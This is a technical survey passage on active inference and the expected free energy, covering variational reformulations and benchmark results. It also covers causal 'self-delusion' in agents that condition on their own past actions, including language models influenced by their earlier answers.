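Supporters of active inference have presented its drive to explore as a consequence of the free energy principle. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct the usual argument. If everything about an organism changes to minimise free energy, its beliefs about its own plans must do so too. The only consistent belief is that it will choose plans that minimise free energy in the future.

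This argument makes the prior over plans a kind of self-prediction. Unlike a self-model, which comes from a record of what the agent has done, this prior comes from a theory of what the agent must be like. It also differs from an action prior because it already includes the goal. In the scheme Torresan and colleagues describe, the agent combines this prior with evidence from past observations about which plan it has been following, much as an agent unaware of its own actions would have to do.

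Millidge and colleagues accept the reasoning but question its last step, which takes EFE to be the free energy of the future. They propose another candidate, which they call the free energy of the future (FEF), and compare the two:

$$\mathrm{FEF} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(s\mid o) - \log\hat p(o,s)\big], \qquad \mathrm{EFE} = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(s\mid\mathbf{a}) - \log\hat p(o,s)\big].$$

Ordinary free energy and the free energy of the future (FEF) both use the agent's belief after an observation, while the expected free energy (EFE) uses its belief from before the observation. EFE therefore equals FEF minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in EFE by construction.

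They also show that FEF is an upper bound on the expected preference cost, just as ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprise. EFE is normally a lower bound. For plan B, for example, the EFE is 0.81 and the preference cost is 1.5. When an agent minimises an upper bound, the cost can't be higher than the value reached, but a low EFE may only mean that the agent expects to learn a lot.

Millidge and colleagues say that FEF actively discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how one writes the goal. If the goal enters through the likelihood, FEF contains the information gain as a cost, like the complexity term in perception. If the goal enters as a preference over observations and inference is exact, FEF reduces to the expected preference cost, which is 1 for plan A and 1.5 for plan B. FEF doesn't reward information in either case, which is enough for their main argument.

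As an alternative, they suggest minimising the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it prefers. This objective contains the same information term as EFE and becomes ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so an agent could use it for both perception and planning. But it also favours states whose observations are uncertain, and this can cancel the benefit of information. For example, suppose a readable sign shows the correct door and a broken one shows a random door. If each displays "left" half the time, the divergence is the same for both.

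*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) develops this into a general distinction between evidence objectives and divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make preferred observations as probable as possible, so the courier robot would take the tunnel. The robot would take the yard under a divergence objective, because it would then try to match its whole predicted distribution to the preferred one, and this matching produces the drive toward information.

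Gershman questions how much the preference prior adds. Calling utility a log probability looks odd because common events can be bad for an agent. For example, someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods. The theory also requires assuming that evolution has made organisms treat harmful states as improbable. Gershman argues that if theorists can choose probabilities to match utilities, planning in active inference is Bayesian decision theory in different notation.

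Gershman adds that valuing information isn't a distinctive prediction either, because an agent that maximises expected utility over several steps will also give up some reward for useful information, as in the example of the prize behind one of two doors. EFE predicts different behaviour when the information is useless or the agent is about to stop acting.

### Replies from variational inference

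Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries offer a constructive reply. They show that an agent can plan with EFE by minimising an ordinary variational free energy, if its model includes three extra factors that they call epistemic priors:

$$\tilde p(\mathbf{a}) \propto \exp\big(\mathcal{H}[q(s\mid\mathbf{a})]\big), \qquad \tilde p(s) \propto \exp\big(-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta\mid s)}\mathcal{H}[q(o\mid s,\theta)]\big),$$

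$$\tilde p(o,s) \propto \exp\big(\mathrm{KL}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)]\big).$$

The prior on plans favours those that could lead to many different states. The prior on states favours those with clear observations, and the prior on observations and states favours combinations that would give the agent information about the parameters. With these priors, free energy equals the average expected free energy (EFE) of the agent's plans plus a complexity cost for changing its beliefs. The distribution over plans that minimises free energy is proportional to $p(\mathbf{a})\exp(-G(\mathbf{a})-C(\mathbf{a}))$, where $p(\mathbf{a})$ is the action prior, $G(\mathbf{a})$ is the plan's EFE and $C(\mathbf{a})$ is its complexity cost.

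This answers the objection that EFE can't be a variational free energy. It doesn't show that the free energy principle requires EFE, because Nuijten and colleagues chose the priors to produce it. The priors also depend on $q$, the belief the agent is still computing, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed in advance. One could write many other bonuses as priors in the same way.

*Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) started from inference-based optimal control with partial observations and derived a formulation equivalent to active inference. If the derivation holds, an engineer can use active inference methods without accepting the free energy principle as a theory of living things.

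Nuijten and colleagues tested the epistemic priors in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that showed which arm held it. Over 200 episodes, agents with the priors always visited the cue and found the reward. Two planners without the priors never visited the cue and succeeded in 48% and 52% of episodes. Another maze combined such a cue with a dial like the one Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used, so the best strategy had to respond to chance outcomes. The agent with the priors succeeded every time, while a standard EFE planner that scored fixed plans visited the cue in 66% of episodes and succeeded in 61%.

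The agents also had to find a key and unlock a door in a grid where they could see only nearby cells. The agent with epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of episodes, as did a planner with a correction for policies but no epistemic priors. A planner with neither succeeded in 4%. The agents saw the key and the door as they moved, so a separate incentive to seek information made no difference.

### A planning correction and an epistemic correction

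Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replaced the epistemic priors with explicit entropy terms. Their result is that EFE-based planning is variational inference with two corrections. If $a_t$ is the action that leads from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, the agent minimises

$$F_{\hat p}[q] + \underbrace{\sum_t \mathcal{H}(a_t\mid s_{t-1})}_{\text{planning correction}} + \underbrace{\sum_t\Big(2\mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t,\theta) - \mathcal{H}(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t) - \mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t)\Big)}_{\text{epistemic correction}}.$$

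Here $F_{\hat p}$ is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from its world model combined with its preferences, and every entropy is an average under $q$.

| Term | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| $F_{\hat p}[q]$ | Keeps beliefs consistent with the world model and the preferences |
| $+\mathcal{H}(a_t\mid s_{t-1})$ | Cancels the bonus for random actions |
| $-\mathcal{H}(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$ | Favours a spread of possible next states, as risk does |
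| $+\mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)$ | Penalises ambiguity |
| $+\mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)-\mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t)$ | Rewards novelty |

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)$ appears twice because it contributes to both ambiguity and novelty. Suppose a sensor reports whether a lift works, the robot thinks both answers equally likely, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. Ambiguity is then 0.33 nats and novelty is 0.37 nats, so together they add 0.33 − 0.37 = −0.04 to the score. A broken sensor that gives random answers has an ambiguity of 0.69 nats and no novelty, so it adds 0.69. The working sensor is preferable because its score is lower.

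The planning correction comes from the work of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. It doesn't prevent optimistic inference by itself, as the earlier gamble example showed.

*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) gave an earlier version of the formula, without the planning correction or the novelty term. The 2026 version also includes an algorithm that passes messages forward and backward through time. These messages resemble the backward messages in Levine's method but have extra factors for the entropy terms. The factors have opposing effects, so the usual convergence guarantees don't apply. The algorithm has to limit how much the factors change on each round, and the researchers set this limit by hand for each environment.

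### Tests in grid worlds

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues compared five planners in three environments, with 1,000 episodes for each. In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes, and a scan makes its sensors almost perfect for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is good before sampling it, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold near hidden dangers, and a scan sharpens its sensors for a single step.

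| Planner | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Both corrections in full | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The earlier method treats epistemic priors as ordinary factors and recomputes them between rounds of inference. It did well in Frozen Lake because a scan leads to a lasting state with low ambiguity. In RockSample, a check gives only one reading, and it is valuable for what that reading reveals about the rock. Only the full planner made these checks, and it collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

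These results support the novelty term, but they provide less evidence about the planning correction. Every planner except the one with no corrections included the planning correction, and none had the epistemic correction alone. The claim that EFE-based planning needs both corrections therefore rests mainly on the mathematics.

The comparison also doesn't show that agents need an information bonus to check rocks. The tested policies choose each action from the current state, which doesn't include what the agent will have learned about the rocks. The planner therefore can't account for sampling a rock only after a good reading, so checking appears useless without the novelty bonus. A planner that chose later actions from its updated beliefs would value checking even without a bonus. Novelty takes less computation than planning this way, but it rewards information the agent will never use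 as much as information it will use.

### EFE in a learned world model

The agents in the grid worlds started with the structure of the model and had only a few unknowns to discover. In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries tested whether EFE could guide an agent that had to learn its world model from scratch.

Their model uses neural networks to turn the current state and action into a list of features, $\phi$. A final layer multiplies the features by weights to predict the change in state. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of this last layer but uses single values for the rest of the network. This gives a simple formula for the expected information about the transition weights:

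$$\text{information gain} = \frac{d}{2}\log\big(1+\phi^\top S\,\phi\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and $S$ summarises how uncertain the weights are. If there is one dimension and one feature that always equals 1, and the prior has precision 1, then $S = 1/(1+n)$ after $n$ observations. The gain is 0.35 nats before any data, 0.05 after nine observations and 0.005 after 99. The agent computes a similar gain for the weights that predict observations.

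The planner looks 40 steps ahead. At each time step, it simulates 16 trajectories, improves its plan with ten steps of gradient descent through the world model, executes one action and replans. It has no value function or learned policy. The agent is given the formula for the reward, but not which states or actions lead to reward.

The tests used four standard control problems with sparse rewards. The agent had to swing a pendulum upright, drive an underpowered car up a hill, swing the tip of a two-link arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. Each method ran for ten episodes, or 3,000 to 5,000 steps, with ten random seeds. The table gives the average share of the tenth episode spent in the goal region:

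| Agent | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFE | 75% | 38% | 21% | 89% |
| EFE agent without information terms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| PETS | 0% | 0% | 3% | 42% |
| PETS with a tuned bonus | 27% | 33% | 13% | 42% |
| MBPO | 23% | 21% | 2% | 30% |
| SAC | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Random actions | 3% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

PETS uses the cross-entropy method to plan with an ensemble of five learned models. It adds a bonus for actions whose outcomes the models disagree about, using whichever of four weights worked best on each problem. MBPO trains a policy on short simulations from a learned model. SAC trains a policy directly on experience, and Nuijten and de Vries included it only for reference because such methods normally need far more data. They also gave PETS smaller networks than the original version used, to match those in their own method, so the comparison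 doesn't show how well the original would have done.

The run without information terms is the cleanest test of their effect, because it used the same model and planner as the full agent. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan the agent can simulate has the same reward, so it has no gradient to follow. On the acrobot, the agent without information terms visited 0.2% of a grid over the possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. The goal was easier to discover on the cart-pole, since random actions swing the pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. With denser rewards on the pendulum and the cart-pole, the agent without information terms succeeded with every seed.

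On the pendulum, the agent's incentive to explore shrank as its model improved. After one episode, the median information gain was 0.105 nats in unvisited states and 0.038 in visited ones. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed about 0.03 nats per step, while the preference penalty fell from 6.9 nats to zero as the pendulum came upright.

The mountain-car result is unclear. These tests continued after the car reached the goal, and a car that passes the hilltop stays in the goal region unless it drives back. Random actions therefore scored 32%, close to the EFE agent's 38%. The EFE agent reached 66% in its second episode but later did worse because its preference peaked on the slope below the hilltop, where it tried to stop.

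Nuijten and de Vries also changed their measure after the runs. They had planned to count successful episodes, but random actions met the acrobot's criterion most of the time. By the original count, the EFE agent succeeded on all four problems with every seed. Its advantage over PETS with a bonus was significant by that count on the mountain car but not on the acrobot, where the EFE agent scored 20 out of 20 and PETS with a bonus scored 18 out of 20 after they added seeds.

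Nuijten and de Vries tested the exploration weight, which multiplies the information gains, separately on three of the problems, with six seeds each. The EFE agent succeeded with every seed at weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 10, it kept exploring in some runs instead of holding the goal, and succeeded with four of the six seeds on the pendulum and two on the cart-pole. For PETS, the best bonus weight ranged from 0 to 10 across the four problems. This suggests EFE needs less tuning, although the two agents also differ in other ways and PETS wasn't tested over the same range.

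The paper describes the work as a proof of concept. The agent retrains its networks on all its data every 100 steps, and its model doesn't learn from new observations in between. The information gains grow with the number of dimensions while the preference doesn't, so larger problems may need a different relative scale. The score also counts the same information again at every step a plan spends in an unfamiliar region, although a second visit would teach the agent less.

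The world model assumes smooth motion and equal noise in every state. When Nuijten and de Vries put walls near the cart, no method succeeded with any of six seeds. Steps with collisions made up 18% of the data but caused 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed. Equal noise also hides a possible problem with the score. The term $-\mathcal{H}(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_t)$ favours uncertainty about the next state, whether that uncertainty comes from weights the agent could learn or from chance. In these tests, chance contributed the same amount everywhere, so it couldn't affect the choice of plan. In a model where noise varied, the same term could draw the agent toward places where its actions had the least predictable effects, even if it had nothing left to learn there.

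## What an agent may conclude from its own past actions

An agent that learns from experience has a record of its past actions. The agent that Nuijten and de Vries tested used each past action as a known input, which helped it interpret the next observation. If an agent's model also assigns probabilities to actions, the agent can treat an action as evidence about its causes. This works well with other people's actions, as when someone sees every car ahead leave the motorway and infers that there is a jam. But an agent that draws such inferences from its own actions can become certain of something it has no evidence for.

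Causal inference distinguishes conditioning on an action from intervening to set it. Conditioning means updating every belief on the fact that the action occurred, including beliefs about its causes. Intervention treats the action as set from outside, so the action is evidence about its effects but not about its causes. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both how much a farmer's sprinkler runs and how much it rains.

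Suppose the dry and wet seasons are equally long. In the dry season, the sprinkler runs on 90% of days and it rains on 10%. In the wet season, the sprinkler runs on 10% of days and it rains on 60%. A visitor who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season, so the visitor's probability of rain falls from 0.35 to 0.15. A farmer who decides to turn the sprinkler on, whatever the season, learns nothing about the season, so the farmer's probability of rain stays at 0.35.

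One factor in the model of the farm gives the probability that the sprinkler runs in each season. An intervention deletes that factor and leaves the others alone. The farmer therefore gives the two seasons equal weight, while the visitor gives the dry season a weight of 0.9:

$$P(\text{rain}\mid \text{on}) = 0.9\times 0.1 + 0.1\times 0.6 = 0.15, \qquad P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{on})) = 0.5\times 0.1 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.35.$$

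### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this to agents that learn by imitation. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's picks $a$ and the results $o$, but the records leave out the prize's position, $\theta$.

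The model predicts the expert well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert has picked box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. The trouble starts when the model has to pick a box itself. It chooses at random, since it has no information about the prize. Suppose it opens box 1. If it conditions on this pick, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0}=1.$$

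The agent is now certain of the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Intervening on the pick leaves the belief about the boxes where it was:

$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12, \qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a=1))=\tfrac12.$$

Once the agent has seen the contents of the box, conditioning weighs each position of the prize by three factors:

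$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto \underbrace{P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{result}}\;\underbrace{P(a\mid\theta)}_{\text{pick}}\;\underbrace{P(\theta)}_{\text{prior}}.$$

Intervention uses only two of them:

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto \underbrace{P(o\mid\theta,a)}_{\text{result}}\;\underbrace{P(\theta)}_{\text{prior}}.$$

The intervention formula omits $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have picked this box. That factor belongs in the calculation when the expert picks, because the expert's pick depends on $\theta$. The agent picked without knowing $\theta$, so its pick is equally probable wherever the prize is. The formula keeps $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, so the agent can still learn from the results of its actions. If it finds a frog in box 1, the intervention formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The conditioning formula gives no answer, because it had given a frog in box 1 zero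 probability, and both positions now have a weight of zero.

Whether a pick is evidence depends on the causal order. If someone put the prize in whichever box the agent picked, the agent would be right to expect it there, and the intervention formula would agree. The records alone can't settle this, since they would look the same in both cases. (A choice can also be sound evidence about other agents who reason in the same way, even though it doesn't cause what they do.)

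Ortega and colleagues point out that control theory and reinforcement learning avoid the error without a special rule. In both, the action is only an input, as in Dawid's account, so the model contains no factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ that could mislead the agent.

### Why imitation leads to Thompson sampling

Over many rounds, an agent that imitates an expert should draw its next action from

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})=\sum_\theta P(a_{t+1}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta\mid do(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t}),$$

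if the hidden $\theta$ stays fixed and the expert's actions depend only on $\theta$. The sum can be hard to compute, but the agent doesn't need it. It can draw one value of $\theta$ from its posterior and then do what the expert would do if that value were true. This produces actions with the same probabilities.

This two-step method is Thompson sampling. Researchers often introduce it as a rule of thumb for exploration, but here it follows from imitating an expert who knows more than the agent. The expert has no need to explore, but the agent explores because it is unsure which version of the expert to copy. It explores less as the results narrow the possibilities.

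An agent that conditions on its past actions can use the same two steps, but it draws $\theta$ from the wrong posterior. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The table shows how the agent's first pull changes its belief that the arm it pulled is the best, starting from 0.20:

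| Result of the pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening on the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

When the agent conditions on its own actions, even a pull that pays nothing makes the arm seem more likely to be the best. This is because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while a missing payout is only three times as likely if it is not. The agent therefore tends to repeat whatever it did first. In two of three 20-pull runs, the conditioning agent settled on a wrong arm. In one of them it pulled the same bad arm 19 times, although only five of the run's 20 pulls paid out. When the agent treated its actions as interventions instead, it chose the best arm in at least four of its last five pulls in all three runs.

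### When the error disappears

The two posteriors agree if the agent can see everything that influenced the expert, because once $\theta$ is known, the expert's pick gives no further information about it. The posteriors also agree if the expert's actions and the results have no hidden common cause.

Good observations can come close to this. Suppose the frog croaks before the agent chooses, and the croak seems to come from the frog's box 90% of the time. The imitating agent opens the silent box with probability 0.9 and finds the prize in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of trials. If it conditions on its pick, it still expects the prize every time, so its forecast is too high by 0.18, compared with 0.5 when there is no croak. If the croak is right 99% of the time, the error falls to 0.02.

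For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical domains. It should do the most damage where observations are ambiguous and the agent can't collect more.

### Choosing a goal is also an action

Some agents plan by asking which actions were associated with success in past records. This can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the courier robot learns from human drivers who hear about crowds on the radio and take the corridor exactly when it is clear. The corridor is clear 30% of the time, and a driver who takes it arrives on time only when it is clear. Trips through the yard are on time 90% of the time. In the records, every corridor trip is on time.

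The robot has no radio. The table shows how it would do under four rules:

| How the robot chooses | Chance of taking the corridor | Chance of arriving on time |
|---|---|---|
| As often as the drivers did | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Conditioning on arriving on time | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| The route with the best record | 1 | 0.30 |
| Always the yard | 0 | 0.90 |

The robot does slightly worse when it conditions on success than when it copies the drivers' frequencies. Russo's guarantee that imitating success never lowers the success rate therefore doesn't extend to demonstrators who knew more than the imitator. Fixing the transition probabilities at their learned values corrects optimistic inference, but it doesn't help here because the learned success rate for the corridor is already 1.

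Ortega and colleagues trace the problem to the goal itself. In the records, a trip's success depended partly on whether the corridor was clear. Choosing "on time" as its goal gives the robot no evidence about the corridor, but conditioning on that goal still raises the probability of a clear corridor from 0.30 to 0.32.

### Teaching a network the difference

A neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence usually has no separate input for $do(a)$. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol the agent observed as different from the same symbol when the agent chose it. A history of three yes-or-no symbols then has 64 possible versions instead of 8, and the network has to learn the right prediction for each.

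Their training method uses an expert who knows $\theta$ and is present while the agent acts. At each step:

1. The agent predicts the expert's action and draws its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the agent for having given that action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues call this the counterfactual signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action.
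3. The environment responds to the agent's action. Training penalises the agent for having given the actual result a low probability, which is the factual signal.

In the prize-or-frog problem, the agent opens a box at random and finds a frog half the time, so the network learns to predict the prize with probability 0.5. If the agent finds a frog in box 1 and has another turn, the expert always names box 2, so the network learns to switch. The proof generalises this example. The agent draws its actions without access to $\theta$, so their probabilities don't vary with $\theta$ and factor out of the average over it. This leaves the interventional probabilities, and a sufficiently flexible network minimises its penalty by matching them.

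In DAgger, an expert also labels the situations that a student reaches. These labels are meant to correct mistakes in situations the expert's demonstrations never covered, so a student that already predicted the expert perfectly would gain little. But when the expert has information hidden from the student, live corrections are necessary however good the student's network is.

Many developers have only recordings. If the agent samples an action that differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a case with a different $\theta$. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't fix this, and Ortega and colleagues left it as an open problem. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the problem as a difference between two distributions. Demonstrations reflect $P(\mathbf{V}^O)$,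 where $\mathbf{V}^O$ contains only the observed variables, but an imitator acting on its own policy $\pi$ produces $P(\mathbf{V}\mid do(\pi))$, where $\mathbf{V}$ also includes the hidden ones.

Researchers have tried several ways to handle hidden confounding. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates variables that only the expert observes from noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. In its airline example, the experts who set profit margins know about seasonal patterns and events, but neither they nor the learner knows the fluctuating operating costs that also affect prices. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that other methods learn an interventional policy from a live demonstrator or a simulator.

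*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) mixes random actions into the demonstrator's policy to break the link between actions and hidden intentions. How well this works depends on what the demonstrator can still see. If the expert in the prize-or-frog problem picks at random in a share $\sigma$ of trials and uses its knowledge of the answer in the rest, the agent learns to expect a prize with probability $1-\sigma/2$, which is still 90% when $\sigma=0.2$. A record of which picks were random would let the agent learn the correct probability from those trials alone, where the prize appears half the time.

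An agent can also correct itself without an expert if it sees the results of its own actions. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on games in which an expert opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed from game to game, and only the expert knew them. Whenever the expert flipped one of these five, it ended up in the right position. The network learned to expect this, and it expected its own guesses to be right too.

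Douglas and colleagues then let the network play, labelled its failed games as failures and trained it on them. Their measure of delusion, a KL divergence between the predicted and true chances that the lock had opened, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network's accuracy barely rose, from 16.3% to 17.1%. One would expect this if the retraining corrected its forecasts but couldn't reveal the hidden part of the code. A network trained only on random play reached 0.05% accuracy, so the original network had already learned most of what it could by training on the expert's games.

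The results of an agent's actions must come from the environment. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text will only confirm its biases, since nothing in the text shows which guesses were wrong.

### Language models and their own answers

A language model's earlier words are also its own past actions. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat the guess as correct and base later sentences on it.

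Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether models are less likely to change an answer when they can see that they gave it. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, passed on advice supposedly from another model, and asked again. In some trials the model could see its original answer, and in others they replaced the answer with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the original was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the original was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer.

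Seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, since it had produced that answer from the same question. But Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the answer, so their test can't distinguish a stronger belief about the city from a tendency to repeat earlier words. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, so they weren't simply resisting change.

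In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) chose the model's first answer himself. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as its reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. He tested 22 open models on 3,600 pairs of questions. The inserted answers did shift later ones, largely through one direction in each model's internal activations. Neutralising that direction left at most 17% of the shift. In the models trained to follow instructions, neutralising a random direction left at least 75%.

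Such a shift isn't always a mistake. In Armstrong's main test, the model answered as a randomly chosen adult in an opinion survey. If the first answer settles which adult it is playing, the later answers should be consistent with that adult. Any program that writes one word at a time must condition on its earlier words to produce coherent text. Those words are sound evidence about the character who is speaking, but not about facts such as a city's latitude.

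Mistakes can spread in a similar way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted errors into a model's history on a long task and found that the more errors there were, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Among models without a separate reasoning stage, larger ones were no less affected. One possible explanation is that a text full of mistakes usually continues with more of them. An agent's self-model should include its past errors as good evidence of how reliable it is, but the agent should not treat them as a reason to make another.

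*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. Errors in the new attempts were similar in structure to the old ones, and external feedback didn't remove the effect. A model that has learned that an attempt failed has little reason to treat it as an expert's work, so hidden causes probably don't explain the whole effect, and some of it looks like plain copying.

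The simplest remedy is to delete the model's earlier answers. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a model to replace one data-visualisation method with another in a program. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code, which caused a bug. With that code removed from the conversation, the model wrote a correct program. In real conversations with four models, replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full text. Omitting the answers entirely reduced quality modestly in the main test, and some requests make no sense without them.

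The benefit of deletion is clearest when a user explains a task bit by bit. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses this as an inequality:

$$p(\text{correct}\mid U_t, A_{t-1}) < p(\text{correct}\mid U_t),$$

where $U_t$ is everything the user has written and $A_{t-1}$ is everything the model has answered. The model's early answers contain guesses about the task that the user's later messages have overtaken.

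Deleting an action from the agent's record removes more information than intervention does. Intervention removes only $P(a\mid\theta)$, the supposed evidence about causes, and keeps the action for interpreting later observations. An agent that finds a frog after deleting the record of which box it opened can't work out where the prize is.

### Agents that do not know what they did

Animals also have to keep track of their own actions. According to a standard theory of motor control, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system. This efference copy lets the brain separate the effects of its own movements from outside events. For example, when people move their eyes, the image on the retina shifts, but the room doesn't seem to move. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this mechanism also explains why people can't tickle themselves.

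Some supporters of active inference argue that humans neither have nor need explicit access to their motor signals. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) tested how much an agent loses without them. An action-aware agent knows what it has done and only has to choose what to do next. An action-unaware agent has to infer its past actions from its observations. It gives each plan $\pi$, which here covers the whole episode including the steps already taken, the probability

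$$q(\pi)\propto\exp(-F_\pi-G_\pi).$$

$F_\pi$ is the plan's variational free energy, which is high when the plan explains past observations poorly. $G_\pi$ is the expected free energy of the plan's remaining steps. For an action-aware agent, all plans share the same past, so past observations can't be evidence for one plan over another.

The study trained ten agents of each kind in two small mazes. In a T-maze, they had to reach a tile in the left arm, and in a nine-cell grid, they had to get from one corner to the opposite one. The agents saw their position at every step and had to learn how each action moved them.

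| | T-maze | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per episode | 3 | 4 |
| Possible plans | 64 | 256 |
| Episodes | 100 | 180 |
| All action-aware agents succeed | From episode 33 | At episode 37 |
| All action-unaware agents succeed | From episode 36 | At episode 38 |

In the T-maze, both kinds of agent succeeded reliably from then on apart from a few lapses, and the action-unaware agents made slightly more mistakes overall. In the grid, neither kind stayed reliable. Their success rates later fell below 50% in some episodes, with the action-unaware agents falling further, and were mostly above 60% from about episode 60. Both kinds had this problem, so not knowing which actions they had taken can't be the main reason for it. In both, the expected free energy sometimes favoured poor plans strongly enough to make them more probable than good ones.

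These mazes made it easy for agents to infer what they had done. Every move had a fixed effect, so once an agent had learned those effects, its change of position usually revealed its action. If moves were unreliable or the agent could not see its position clearly, many plans would fit the same observations. Inferring past actions also takes more computation, because an action-unaware agent keeps a separate set of beliefs about its past for every plan (256 in the grid), while an action-aware agent keeps only one.

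When two plans explain the observations equally well, the action-unaware agent relies on their scores, $G_\pi$. If one plan's score is better (lower) by 1 nat, the agent gives that plan a probability of 0.73, even as an account of what it has already done. This is the correct prior rather than wishful thinking if the agent originally drew its plan at random from the same probabilities, because it then follows the better plan 73% of the time.

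Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024), in *From pixels to planning*, built an agent whose model doesn't explicitly represent actions. It plays a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to return a bouncing ball. They recorded 21,280 frames of random play and selected 1,024 frames from stretches that ended in a hit and contained no misses. The model learned from these frames which events follow which. During play, it predicts the coming images, and a separate step moves the paddle to its predicted position. Friston and colleagues compare this to a body in which reflexes carry out the brain's predictions about movement, with no need for motor commands.

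The model therefore represents nothing as caused by the agent. The paddle is an object that moves on the screen, just like the ball. Friston and colleagues describe the agent as imagining its own future, "unaware it is the author of its sensorium", meaning everything it senses. They specified that the agent could control the order of large-scale events, but this control appears in the agent's model only as a prior belief that the next event will lie on a path to a hit.

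The agent never missed the ball in Pong, but it occasionally missed in a version of Breakout where the ball sometimes restarted from a random position. The paddle moved at random in the original recordings, but in the successful frames selected from them, it always ends up where the ball lands. A model that learns from the selected frames could treat the paddle's position as evidence of where the ball is going, as the imitator in the prize-or-frog problem does with its own pick. In Pong this probably does little harm, because the ball is visible and moves predictably. If something hid the ball for part of its flight, the agent could mistake its own movement of the paddle for evidence about the ball.

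## Robot models that predict video and their own actions together

Friston's Pong agent predicted the coming images, and a separate step moved the paddle to match them. Many recent robot controllers use a similar approach with real cameras and arms. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls these controllers world action models. For the next few seconds, the networks predict both what the robot's cameras will show and what the robot will do.

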